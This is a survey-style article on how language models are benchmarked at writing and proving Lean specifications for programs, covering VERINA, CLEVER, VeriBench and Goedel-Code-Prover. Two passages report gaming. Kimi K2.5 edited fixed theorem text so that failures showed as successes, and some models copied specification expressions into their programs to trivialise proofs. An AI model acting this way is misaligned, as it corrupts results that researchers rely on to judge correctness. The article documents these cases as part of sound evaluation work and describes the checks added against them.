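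Both kinds of model scored higher when they could revise in response to Lean's errors than when they made the same number of independent attempts. The best result after 64 rounds was 20.1%. It probably came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, since *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) lists that prover as the earlier baseline, at 20.0% with 64 turns. If so, a 7-billion-parameter model held the top score on VERINA for a while.

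That lead is less clear on the harder tasks. With 64 rounds of revision, o4-mini went from solving 8 to 24 of the 108 tasks from Dafny collections, but only from 1 to 5 of the 81 students' tasks. Ye and colleagues found that o4-mini still gained more from revision on the students' tasks than the specialized provers did. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but there is no sign in them that specialized training helped most on the hardest proofs.

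Many of the general models' failures had simple causes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left a placeholder such as `sorry` in about half of its failed proofs, and in 71% of its failed proofs on the students' tasks. Between 13% and 36% of failures, depending on the model, came from names of lemmas, commands or constants that Lean didn't recognize. Library search should prevent many of these errors. The models' successful proofs also suggest that they know the library poorly. Human-written proofs average about 170 characters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's grew past 1,200 after many revisions. Ye and colleagues saw models proving tedious intermediate facts that existing lemmas or automation would have covered.

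CLEVER's first results were just as low. The best configuration, Copra with Claude 3.7, wrote and proved 14 of the 161 programs within a 600-second limit. Copra is the step-by-step agent also used in the Rocq runs on NTP4VC. The best end-to-end result, which also requires an accepted specification, was 1 of 161.

### Agents against a whole-proof model

Sosso and colleagues then compared a wider range of systems on proof alone, as a preliminary experiment for their study of CLEVER. They took the 43 CLEVER entries with a program, six example entries from the same benchmark, and all of VERINA, and removed the English descriptions. In the course of the runs, the systems exposed errors in 17 of the CLEVER entries and 6 of the VERINA entries. That left 32 and 183:

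| System | Kind | CLEVER (32) | VERINA, from Dafny (106) | VERINA, from students (77) | VERINA, all (183) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | general model as agent | 32 | 102 | 57 | 159 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | general model as agent | 31 | 96 | 40 | 136 |
| Aristotle | specialized system | 28 | 89 | 43 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | specialized, whole proof | 7 | 31 | 3 | 34 |
| grind | Lean command | 5 | 31 | 2 | 33 |
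| LeanHammer | hammer | 4 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Kimina-Prover had proved 84% of MiniF2F at pass@32 in the LongCat team's comparison, but here it did hardly better than `grind`, an automatic proof command that comes with Lean and uses no language model. `grind` alone solved more of VERINA than any model in Ye and colleagues' one-trial test. They mention it only as new automation that should help future provers, so better tools in Lean itself may explain part of the gap between early and later scores.

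The systems were tested under different conditions, so these results don't show that general models are four times as good as specialized ones at this. Kimina-Prover wrote one proof per task and received no error messages. Claude Code had three independent attempts, each with the compiler and library search available throughout, and Numina-Lean-Agent had three rounds with still more tools. Sosso and colleagues attribute the agents' success largely to compiler feedback and think whole-proof models might improve a lot with it.

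The scaffold could account for the whole fourfold gap between Claude Code and Kimina-Prover. Gloeckle and colleagues cite another evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.5 proved only 10% of VERINA with 16 rounds of revision. In Claude Code, with Lean and a package of instructions for using it, the same model proved 74% of the sound tasks. The two runs surely differ in other ways, but the sevenfold difference between them is larger than the gap between Claude Code and Kimina-Prover.

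The top three systems on VERINA all worked with Lean during the proof, and one of them, Aristotle, is specialized. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, searches over the states of a proof. It came within four tasks of Claude Code on VERINA overall and was slightly ahead on the students' tasks. The two agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 differed by 23 tasks, mostly students' tasks, perhaps because only Numina-Lean-Agent could consult other models.

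The experiment also gives no direct evidence about small provers, because Kimina-Prover has 72 billion parameters. Sosso and colleagues chose it as the strongest open model of its kind on MiniF2F, although Goedel-Prover-V2-32B scored higher on that benchmark in the LongCat team's table.

In their main study, Sosso and colleagues ran newer general models as agents on CLEVER's second stage, where the model writes both the program and its proof. With one attempt per entry, GPT-5.4 certified 105 of the 161 programs, Claude Opus 4.6 certified 104, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 certified 77. The best original result was 14, but with a ten-minute limit, whereas the newer models had one hour (four hours for Kimi). About half of CLEVER's reference specifications contain errors, which makes some of the tasks impossible. On the 78 entries that Sosso and colleagues consider sound, the three agents certified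 72, 70 and 53 respectively.

In early runs, Kimi often edited text it was supposed to leave alone, for example by adding a hypothesis to the theorem, and some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. The researchers changed their software to restore the original text and make the model continue.

### Imperative programs with WybeCoder

The programs in VERINA and CLEVER are written in the style of mathematical functions, while most real programs use loops and variables that change. Gloeckle and colleagues translated both benchmarks so that a model gets a specification and must write an imperative program and its proof. This task, called vericoding, differs from proving a given program correct, but the specifications are largely the same.

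WybeCoder runs on a verification framework inside Lean. The framework generates verification conditions and tries an SMT solver first, as Dafny does. If the solver can't prove a condition, it becomes an ordinary Lean goal, which the model can prove step by step. In Dafny, the model would have to guess what the solver was missing.

One VERINA task asks for the sum of the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers, and its specification gives a formula for 15 times the result. GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds one power at a time to a running total `acc`. Its invariant after i passes was

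15 · acc = i (2i − 1)(2i + 1)(12i² − 7).

At the end i equals n, so this formula has to agree with the one in the specification, n (2n + 1)(7 + 24n³ − 12n² − 14n). Proving this on paper takes one line, in which you multiply (2n − 1) by (12n² − 7). GPT-5's Lean proof took 82 lines, probably because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero and the usual rules of algebra don't apply directly.

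With 16 agents per task and up to 32 turns each, the models solved these percentages:

| Model | VERINA | CLEVER, imperative translation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 32.8 |

The VERINA column includes 12 tasks for which the agents proved that no program could meet the specification. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 128 of 189, or 68%. Gloeckle and colleagues corrected the faulty specifications they found in CLEVER, so their scores there aren't directly comparable with results on the original benchmark. The agents could make up to 512 model calls per task, but a single agent with 32 turns reached 55% on VERINA.

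A model that writes its own program can take advantage of a careless specification. In one VERINA task, the program must count the numbers in an array that are below a threshold, and the postcondition contains an expression that computes exactly this count. If the program copies the expression, there is almost nothing left to prove. Ye and colleagues say they wrote the specifications so that no one could use them directly as code, but Gloeckle and colleagues found that the problem is common. They used a language model to reject programs that only wrap such an expression. In a test with GPT-5, this check lowered the score from 75.1% to 51.9%. Every score in the table comes from runs with the check.

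WybeCoder also has a second mode, which assigns each unproved condition to a separate agent. If a condition appears false, its agent can request a change to the program or an invariant, and the system keeps any finished proofs that the change doesn't affect. Gloeckle and colleagues used this mode to run one of the few tests of a specialized prover inside an agent scaffold. GPT-5 alone solved 57.7% of VERINA with up to 128 agents per task, while GPT-5 combined with Goedel Prover solved 40.7% with up to 512. Excluding the 12 impossible specifications, GPT-5 alone solved 97 tasks and the combination solved 65.

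Presumably GPT-5 wrote the programs in the combined run and Goedel Prover proved the conditions. If so, this is stronger evidence against the specialized prover than anything in Sosso and colleagues' experiment, because the benchmark and scaffold were the same and the prover had the larger number of agents. It still isn't decisive, because Goedel Prover was trained on mathematics and the framework's conditions would have been unlike its training data, as those of NTP4VC were. A model trained only to write proofs may also be poor at recognizing that a condition is false and the program needs to change.

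The second mode also produced the longest proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 verified Heapsort, a hard textbook example, using 357 agents in total, after the researchers had split it into three procedures and specified each one. With the same help, it verified two of the three procedures for Quicksort and two of three for a merge sort.

### Refutations and scores near 100%

Developers have since reported nearly perfect results on VERINA's original proof task. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, from December 2025, put Aristotle at 96.8%. Shanker (2025), who works at Harmonic, explained in a Lean forum post, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, that this figure includes 160 statements the system proved and 23 it disproved by finding a counterexample. So in about one task in eight, the supplied program didn't meet the supplied specification. The score is 84.7% if only proofs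 count, but at most 166 of the statements can be true, and Aristotle proved 160 of them.

In the earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues removed only 6 VERINA entries as faulty. If their copy of the benchmark had the same errors as Harmonic's, up to 17 of the 183 tasks they kept were impossible, and Numina-Lean-Agent's 159 was close to the maximum possible. Aristotle proved 132 tasks when they ran it and 160 when its developer, Harmonic, did. The two versions of VERINA may have differed, and Harmonic may have used a newer system or more computation, but a 28-task difference between results for Aristotle is a good reason to be careful with small gaps between systems.

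Gloeckle and colleagues question how much Harmonic's score reflects progress in writing code, because VERINA's specifications contain expressions that a program could copy. That objection seems misplaced, since Aristotle attempted the part of the benchmark where the program is given. They also object, fairly, that outsiders couldn't examine the results.

Logical Intelligence reports that its specialized Aleph prover scores 100% on VERINA. If Harmonic's counterexamples are right, a perfect score must either count refutations or come from a corrected version of the tasks.

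A general model has reached the same level. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon Web Services, report that Claude Fable 5, with no extra training, settled all 189 VERINA tasks using their scaffold EasyProver, proving or refuting each one. On CLEVER it settled 113 of the 143 tasks that still work in a current version of Lean. It also settled 597 of the 600 NTP4VC conditions translated into Lean, including 9 that it proved false.

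EasyProver's results count as pass@1, but a single run can involve many agents. An agent can start others to work on a lemma or try an alternative approach, each with its own copy of the files, and those agents can start more. The hardest proofs used over 300 agents. Ganguly and colleagues didn't run Claude Fable 5 with ordinary access to Lean for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this setup VERINA requires.

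On VERINA, the best specialized systems and the best general models are level, as they are on competition mathematics. The general small provers that led the first ranking have not been tested under comparable conditions. Goedel-Code-Prover, which was trained on proofs about programs, has the highest score for a small model, at 68.8%.

Since these benchmarks leave little room for improvement, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder set called AEGIS. A coding agent solves LeetCode problems in Rust, Aeneas translates the solutions into Lean, and another agent writes specifications for them. Unlike most of VERINA's functions, the translated programs can overflow a 32-bit integer or fail on an array access, and the proof has to show that neither happens. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but 31% of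 those that give an explicit contract for the program. Some of the unproved statements may be false, because a language model wrote them and the researchers removed only those that a quick search for counterexamples could refute. No other prover's results on AEGIS are available yet.

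## Writing the specification as well as the proof

In the tests so far, all the systems were given their specifications. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the specification, usually from a description in ordinary language, and a proof checker can't verify that it captures what was intended. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list meets this specification, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. The proof is sound, but the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input.

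Writing specifications is harder to measure and to train for than writing proofs. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean can check each proof a model writes, but no tool can definitively determine whether a specification captures what the user wanted. Developers train most specialized provers by giving them theorem statements and rewarding the proofs that Lean accepts, which doesn't teach a prover to write the statements.

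Specialized provers have almost no scores on this task. The specification scores on CLEVER and VERINA seem to come only from general models. The only exception appears to be Leanstral v2, a model specialized for Lean, which has a score on the newer benchmark VeriBench.

### CLEVER's four steps

An automatically generated specification can be very weak. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, a problem about the cheapest way to win an election by buying votes. The specification consists of four theorems, such as that the cost is never negative, and a program that always returns zero satisfies all four. CLEVER therefore uses a human-written reference specification for each problem, which took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. In the first of its two stages, the model writes a specification without seeing the reference, then proves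 it equivalent to the reference. In the second, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference.

Lean checks both proofs, so scoring requires no test cases or human judge. The program has to meet the reference specification rather than the model's own, so a model that fails the first half can still succeed in the second. Solving a problem end to end requires both proofs.

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. The reference specification requires that the result minus x minus y is zero, while a model would naturally write that the result equals x + y. The two are equivalent by simple algebra. Thakur and colleagues chose the roundabout form so that a model couldn't copy the program out of the specification, which Gloeckle and colleagues later found was possible in VERINA. However, this form makes equivalence harder to prove. In the 2025 runs, the successful equivalence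 proofs averaged between 16 and 38 lines, depending on the system, compared with 6 to 14 for the proofs about programs. No system proved more than three equivalences within the ten-minute limit, and problem 53 was the only one that any system solved end to end.

### Errors in half of the references

These low scores were partly due to flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 through all four steps as agents with access to Lean and library search. If an agent couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent, it had to say whether one was wrong or both were defensible readings of the description, and support its answer with an argument or a counterexample. The agents often judged the reference specification to be wrong, and in the final count 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to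 the CLEVER team, who accepted them all and are correcting the benchmark.

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain mistakes in how they express the requirement in Lean. Twelve are missing parentheses. Lean groups "and" more tightly than "implies", so without them the formula can mean something quite different from what its author intended. Other references state the wrong requirement. In a problem about encrypting text, the reference shifts the letters in the wrong direction and so specifies decryption. Another specifies the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

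People had written and reviewed all of these specifications, and an earlier round of automatic testing had flagged only 18 entries. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications, because a program can often satisfy a specification that misstates the task. Comparing the reference with an independently written specification exposed most of the rest.

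### "And" in place of "implies"

The most common mistake in expressing a requirement, with 15 cases, was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "P implies Q". Problem 49 is one of them. It asks for the remainder when 2 to the power n is divided by p, which makes sense only if p is positive. In simplified form, the faulty reference and the intended one are:

```lean
def reference (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (n p : Nat) : Prop :=
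  0 < p ∧ f n p = 2 ^ n % p

def intended (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (n p : Nat) : Prop :=
  0 < p → f n p = 2 ^ n % p
```

The only difference is the symbol after `0 < p`. In `intended`, `0 < p` is a precondition. If p is zero, the precondition is false, which makes the implication true whatever the program returns. In `reference`, `0 < p` is part of what has to be true, so if p is zero, the whole statement is false whatever the program returns. The correctness theorem covers all values of n and p, including zero, so no program can satisfy it, and a model that writes a good program for this problem cannot prove it correct.

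Confusing a condition with a requirement can also make a specification too weak. Problem 72 asks whether a list is a palindrome with a sum of at most w. The reference specification requires that if the answer is true, the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w, and that if either condition fails, the answer is false. It never requires the answer to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. Thakur and colleagues had presented this specification in their paper as a good example of how to avoid giving away the program.

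### Equivalence between impossible specifications

CLEVER's equivalence test is also flawed, because it can accept a specification unrelated to the reference. For every program f, the model must prove that f meets the reference on all inputs if and only if f meets the model's specification on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, both sides are false for every f, which makes the "if and only if" statement true and the specifications count as equivalent.

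The faulty reference above shows how easily this can happen. Here is a specification that requires the program to return 7, with a complete proof that it is equivalent to `reference`:

```lean
def unrelated (f : Nat → Nat → Nat) (n p : Nat) : Prop :=
  0 < p ∧ f n p = 7

theorem equivalent : ∀ f,
    (∀ n p, reference f n p) ↔ (∀ n p, unrelated f n p) := by
  intro f
  constructor <;> intro h <;>
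    exact absurd (h 0 0).1 (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

The proof has to derive each side from the other. It assumes that one side holds for all n and p, sets both variables to zero, and obtains `0 < 0`. Anything follows from this contradiction, including the other side. The proof never uses remainders or the number 7.

In the audit, Claude proved two equivalences of this kind, on problems 67 and 160. Five other equivalences that Lean accepted on faulty entries were not much better, because in three the model had made the same mistake as the reference, and the other two relied on a faulty helper function that came with the problem.

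Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications separately on each input. This would reject `unrelated`, because when n is 0 and p is 5, a program that returns 7 meets `unrelated` but not `reference`. They also suggest requiring, for each specification, a program that provably meets it.

### The agents' results

The table below shows the audit's main counts. The agents wrote their specifications under two prompts, one with extra guidance and examples, and the table counts a success if either attempt succeeded. They had one attempt at proving each program correct against the reference specification.

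| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own specification judged valid (of 161) | 158 | 150 | 140 |
| Own specification proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| Program certified against the reference (of 161) | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Same, sound entries only (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| End to end by CLEVER's rules (of 161) | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| End to end against own specification judged valid (of 157) | 151 (96.2%) | 142 (90.4%) | 118 (75.2%) |

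The agents solved about a third of the problems or fewer under CLEVER's own rules, but most of them against their own specifications. The totals in the table differ because Sosso and colleagues excluded different entries for each measure. Four entries are impossible under any specification. One of them would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which is an open problem.

The certification counts also include proofs against wrong specifications, which are little evidence that a program is correct. Claude certified 34 programs against faulty references, about a third of its total, while GPT-5.4 certified 33 and Kimi certified 24. Lean accepted all of these proofs.

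Faulty references explain most of the gap between valid specifications and proved equivalences. On 13 other entries the reference was sound, but the agents read the description differently and none of their specifications matched. One problem, for example, is to return the positive numbers in a list. The reference allows them in any order, while the agents required the original order, and both readings are reasonable. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 entries it had failed to match with the guided prompt. It wrote 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 entries, were equivalent to the reference. A single reference is evidently a poor standard when the description is ambiguous.

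### How far to trust the audit

The end-to-end figures in the last row depend on the agents' judgement of their own work. The CLEVER team confirmed the errors in the references, but nobody outside the project reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote. A specification counted as valid if a new run of the same system found nothing wrong with it while attempting the equivalence proof. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's output and found its reasoning reliable, but a system that judges its own specifications leniently would still score higher than a strict one. The differences between the three percentages are therefore hard to interpret. Proved equivalence on the 80 entries with sound references is a more demanding measure, and it gives 61 for Claude, 58 for GPT-5.4 and 44 for Kimi. This probably understates their ability, since it counts every different reading of a problem as a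 failure.

The evidence about the references is much stronger. Sosso and colleagues compiled their list of 81 faulty entries (80 faulty references and one with a faulty helper function) from Claude's runs. GPT-5.4, Kimi or both independently flagged the reference in 77 of them. GPT-5.4 also flagged eight references classed as sound in the audit, mostly in cases where two readings were possible.

CLEVER has been public since February 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. This could have raised their scores, though they had little to memorize because the benchmark includes complete correctness proofs for only 4 entries and no equivalence proofs. Prior exposure also can't easily explain how the models found errors in the references, since a model that remembered the references would have been more likely to repeat their mistakes. Sosso and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, whose stated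 knowledge cutoff is September 2024, on 16 randomly chosen entries. It flagged 7 of the 9 faulty references and none of the other 7. It solved 11 of the 16 entries end to end, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4, but it is also an older model, so the difference doesn't show how much prior exposure helped.

Kimi's edits to fixed text threatened the results more directly. Besides adding hypotheses to theorems, it sometimes rewrote a fixed specification, which can make an impossible proof easy. Sosso and colleagues added a check that runs before Kimi reports its result. It confirms that the fixed sections are unchanged and that the model hasn't added an axiom or redeclared a given definition. Kimi gets up to three retries, after which the attempt counts as a failure.

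### Stricter tests for VERINA

VERINA mostly scores specifications on test cases, including wrong outputs that the postcondition should reject and invalid inputs that the precondition should reject. With this method, the wording of a specification doesn't matter, but a weak specification can pass if the tests are too easy or incomplete.

Nair and colleagues constructed an extreme example by hand, a specification whose postcondition passes every test but whose precondition rejects every input the program is supposed to handle. Any program satisfies the specification on those inputs, because it sets no requirements for them. It would still get a perfect score if only the postcondition were scored. The example doesn't show how often models make this mistake, but it is a good reason to score preconditions and postconditions separately.

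They also compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to write specifications, and found that measures of similarity to the reference were unreliable. One method ranked second on VERINA when they averaged all its available scores, but fourth on the 32 tasks where they could measure all four methods.

In May 2026, *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger set of tests for the same 189 tasks. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, correct input-output pairs from about 6 to 370, and invalid inputs from fewer than one to 119.

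Even a bad specification rejects most randomly chosen wrong outputs, because they are obviously wrong. To find wrong outputs that are harder to reject, Bai and colleagues had several language models write specifications, then had another model write programs that exploit weaknesses in those specifications. They ran these programs and kept each output that differed from the reference program's output but that the specification accepted. One such program for a sorting task returns the first element repeated as many times as the list is long. A specification that requires only ascending order and the right length would accept this output.

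The new tests lowered the scores of all eight models. GPT-5.5 fell from 68.78% to 44.44% on specifications, or from 130 tasks to 84. Bai and colleagues call this 24.34-percentage-point drop a relative reduction, but the relative reduction is about 35%. GPT-5.5's score for writing programs fell much less, from 96.83% to 86.24%. Claude Opus 4.7's score on specifications fell from between 64.55% and 77.78% to between 45.50% and 50.26%. Its scores are ranges because Lean couldn't settle some test cases.

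Some of this drop may come from errors in VERINA. The new tests treat the reference program's output as correct, but Harmonic used its prover and found that about one in eight of VERINA's programs didn't meet its specification. Adding tests makes it more likely that a model will lose credit for a correct specification because the program is faulty. The same could happen on a task with several correct answers if the tests accept only one. Bai and colleagues don't estimate how many tasks this affects.

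Even so, a score of 44% is hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that the agents wrote valid specifications for at least 87% of CLEVER's problems. The benchmarks and models differ, and the agents could use Lean to revise their work while the models on VERINA had one attempt. But the methods of judging specifications also differed, and it seems likely that tests designed to exploit weak specifications would have found faults in some specifications that the agents approved.

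### VeriBench and a specialized model

CLEVER and VERINA start from a description of what the program should do, whereas *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, starts from existing code. An agent receives a Python file and must translate the program into Lean, state theorems that capture its intended behaviour, and prove them. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 has 452 tasks, ranging from introductory exercises and standard-library functions to programs inspired by cryptography, aerospace and medical devices.

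The score for each task is the fifth root of the product of five numbers between 0 and 1, so a value near zero for any of them pulls the score down. The numbers measure whether Lean accepts the file, whether the theorems have complete proofs, how well the theorems cover those in a human-curated reference, whether the reference passes its own tests, and whether its proofs are complete. OpenAI's agent Codex scored 0.42, Claude Code 0.36, and Leanstral v2 0.23.

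Two of the five numbers measure the reference rather than the agent, which raises every agent's score and narrows the gaps. In a longer preprint, Miranda and colleagues also report a score based only on the agent's work. On this measure, Codex running GPT-5.4 scored 0.29, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22, and Leanstral v2 scored 0.10. The preprint's five-part scores are the same as the conference version's and come from 176 Lean formalizations, not the full set of tasks.

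Lean accepted every file that Codex and Claude Code produced, but the theorems in them covered only about a tenth of what the reference theorems did. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as hard as proving them. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a language model measured the coverage. Its ratings correlated with those of five human raters at 0.52, or 0.70 after calibration, and it was worse at ranking answers. Low coverage also doesn't mean that the theorems were wrong, because an agent that sees only the Python code may state different but equally useful properties, much as the agents on CLEVER interpreted descriptions differently from the reference.

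Leanstral's result is the only direct evidence on whether training for Lean helps a model write specifications, and it suggests that this training isn't enough to match a frontier general model. The preprint reports consistently compiling files only for Codex and Claude Code, so part of Leanstral's deficit may come from files that didn't compile rather than from poorly chosen theorems.

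## An 8B model trained on program proofs: Goedel-Code-Prover

The small specialized provers in the earlier tests learned mostly from mathematics, so their low scores don't show what a small model could do after training on proofs about programs. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prove Lean theorems about programs, and built a search procedure that uses it to split each theorem into lemmas. The model and search procedure together achieved the 68.8% on VERINA mentioned earlier. Anyone can download the model under an Apache 2.0 licence, but its model card, *Goedel-Code-Prover-8B*, describes it as designed to work inside such a search.

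### Why mathematical training transfers poorly

Li and colleagues give three reasons why provers trained on mathematics do badly on programs. One is that hardly anyone writes out in ordinary language how to prove that a program meets its specification. Language models learn to plan mathematical proofs from textbooks, competition solutions and online discussions, which show how mathematicians break a hard proof into steps. Without similar text about programs, Li and colleagues argue, models propose lemmas that are false or no easier to prove than the original theorem.

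New definitions are another obstacle. Lean's library has no lemmas about a program's own functions, so the proof has to establish every fact it uses about them.

Program proofs also need different tactics, the commands that carry out the steps of a Lean proof. Mathematical proofs rely heavily on tactics for algebra and inequalities, such as `linarith`. Programs work on lists, machine integers and graphs, so their proofs need induction, simplification and general automation such as `grind`. According to Li and colleagues, models trained on mathematics often fail to use these tactics correctly, even when the lemma is well chosen.

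All three reasons are plausible, but Li and colleagues don't test them separately. The problem of new definitions has the best outside support, because the small provers in *TheoremBench* did better when given the missing lemmas, though that test was in mathematics.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

The paper's running example is a function that receives a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice. It has to return the number that appears once, so for [4, 7, 4] the answer is 7. The program uses a helper, `filterlist x nums`, which returns all copies of x in the list. Here is a simplified version of the theorem after the model has split it into two lemmas:

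```lean
theorem L1 (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) :
    (filterlist (findSingle nums) nums).length = 1 := by sorry

theorem L2 (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) (x : Int)
    (hx : x ∈ nums) (hne : x ≠ findSingle nums) :
    (filterlist x nums).length = 2 := by sorry

theorem findSingle_correct (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) :
    nums.length > 0 ∧
    (filterlist (findSingle nums) nums).length = 1 ∧
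    ∀ x ∈ nums, x = findSingle nums ∨
      (filterlist x nums).length = 2 := by
  refine ⟨?_, L1 nums h, fun x hx => ?_⟩
  · cases nums with
    | nil => simpa [filterlist] using L1 [] h
    | cons _ _ => simp
  · by_cases e : x = findSingle nums
    · exact Or.inl e
    · exact Or.inr (L2 nums h x hx e)
```

The first lemma is that the returned number appears exactly once, and the second is that every other number appears twice. Both are still unproved, but the main theorem has a complete proof that uses them. Lean checks this proof, which establishes that the lemmas imply the theorem. The proof has to use every lemma, so the model can't add irrelevant ones.

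A model could still pass this check with a false lemma. For example, if a lemma claims that some list is empty and has a positive length, the main theorem follows from the contradiction, but nobody can prove the lemma. The system therefore tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs and rejects the whole split if it finds a counterexample. This test, called quickcheck, can miss a false lemma, which wastes search time but doesn't produce a wrong proof, because Lean still requires a proof of every lemma.

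On VERINA, 59.4% of the trained model's attempts to split a goal into lemmas failed because the lemmas didn't yield a valid proof of the goal. Quickcheck refuted at least one lemma in 46.4% of runs.

If a split passes, its lemmas replace the goal on a list of open goals. The model then tries to split whichever open goal has the most operators, such as "and", "for all", addition or a list function. This first stage lasts up to 128 rounds, or until another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open.

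In the second stage, the model writes a proof for each remaining lemma, Lean compiles it, and the model edits it in response to any error messages, for up to 128 rounds per lemma. The whole run is limited to 30 minutes. The system's finished proof for the example has six lemmas and over 130 lines. Its proofs on VERINA average 17 lemmas and 167 lines, and the longest has 680 lines.

### Counting operators

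The search needs a way to tell a useful split from a useless one before it has proved anything. Li and colleagues use the number of operators in a statement, d, as a rough measure of its difficulty. For a goal G and lemmas with operator counts d₁ to dₖ, they first combine the lemmas' counts into one number:

D = T · ln(e^(d₁/T) + … + e^(dₖ/T))

The temperature T is a positive constant. When T is small, D is close to the largest of the counts, so the hardest lemma dominates. The score is then

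S = max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

if the split passes both checks, and 0 if it fails either one.

By Li and colleagues' count, the goal in the example has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1 for illustration,

D = ln(e⁷ + e⁸) = 8 + ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 8.31

S = 1 − 8.31/18 ≈ 0.54.

A model that restated the goal as its only lemma would get D = 18 and a score of 0. The temperature also sets the penalty for using many lemmas, because k lemmas with d operators each give D = d + T ln k. At T = 1 the penalty is mild, and 32 lemmas with 7 operators each would still score 0.42. At T = 10, the split into lemmas with 7 and 8 operators would score only about 0.20.

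Operator counts ignore meaning, so a short lemma can score as easier than a long one even when it is much harder to prove. In one of two checks of the measure, Li and colleagues paired VERINA tasks that the system went on to prove with tasks it didn't, and the proved task had the better score in about 90% of pairs. This probably overstates how well the score identifies good splits, because they used a raw version that measures the difficulty left after splitting, and simple tasks could do well on that version however the model splits them.

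The researchers also applied the operator formula to 32 Lean theorems that people had divided into lemmas. Of the 14 theorems about program correctness, 9 got a positive score. The 18 on other subjects, including all ten from pure mathematics, got zero. The measure seems suited to programs, whose specifications often unfold into many operators. But a model would have scored zero for the human-written lemmas in five of the program proofs.

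### Training on frontier models' proofs

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a small general model from Alibaba. They collected about 5,000 programming problems, partly from LeetCode, and had GPT-5.2 write them as Lean programs with specifications. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash then produced examples of both stages of the search, splitting a goal and proving a lemma. The researchers kept a split only if it passed the checks with a positive score, and a proof only if Lean's kernel accepted it. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the remaining 281,000 splits and 151,000 proofs.

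A shorter phase of reinforcement learning followed, with 100 training steps on 16 GPUs. For each goal the model wrote eight splits, and training made the ones with above-average scores more likely. Proving a lemma gives only a pass or a fail, a much weaker signal than a score between 0 and 1. When Li and colleagues combined the two objectives, the model stopped improving at proving lemmas, so they kept training that skill by imitation. The model attempted each lemma first, a frontier model took over after a set number of failures, and the successful proofs became new training examples. They also added lemmas from successful splits to the training problems, which gave the model a growing supply of easier goals.

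During training, the small model depends on frontier models for its formal problems, its examples, and the proofs it couldn't find itself, but it doesn't need them afterwards. A laboratory that wanted a prover free of frontier models' influence, for example because it distrusted them, couldn't get one from this training method without changing it. Lean would still check every final proof, so the main concern would be what else the small model had learned from the frontier models.

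Since some of VERINA's harder tasks also come from LeetCode, the researchers checked for overlap. They removed training problems with the same title or description as a test task. No test program shared 200 or more consecutive characters with a training program. A comparison of meaning flagged only two tasks, both in VERINA, and in each case the specification or program differed materially from its training match. This makes copied proofs unlikely. But unlike the mathematical provers, the model was trained on much the same kind of problem as the test, in Lean files with explicit preconditions and postconditions.

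### Results against one-shot provers

Li and colleagues tested the model on VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms. Only VERINA comes with all its programs, so GPT-5.2 wrote the ones for CLEVER and AlgoVeri, and the researchers checked them by hand. The task is then the same on all three benchmarks, namely to prove that a given program meets its specification. The table shows percentages proved. The baselines' ranges are the ones that Ganguly and colleagues list:

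| System | VERINA (189) | CLEVER (161) | AlgoVeri (77) | Best overall (427) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B with search | 68.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Four mathematical provers | 15.9–24.3 | 23.0–25.5 | 19.5–23.4 | 23.8 |
| Five frontier models | 10.6–19.6 | 11.2–23.6 | 5.2–18.2 | 18.5 |

BFS-Prover-V2-32B was the best of the mathematical provers overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the frontier models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Pro. Its highest score on any of the benchmarks was 23.6%.

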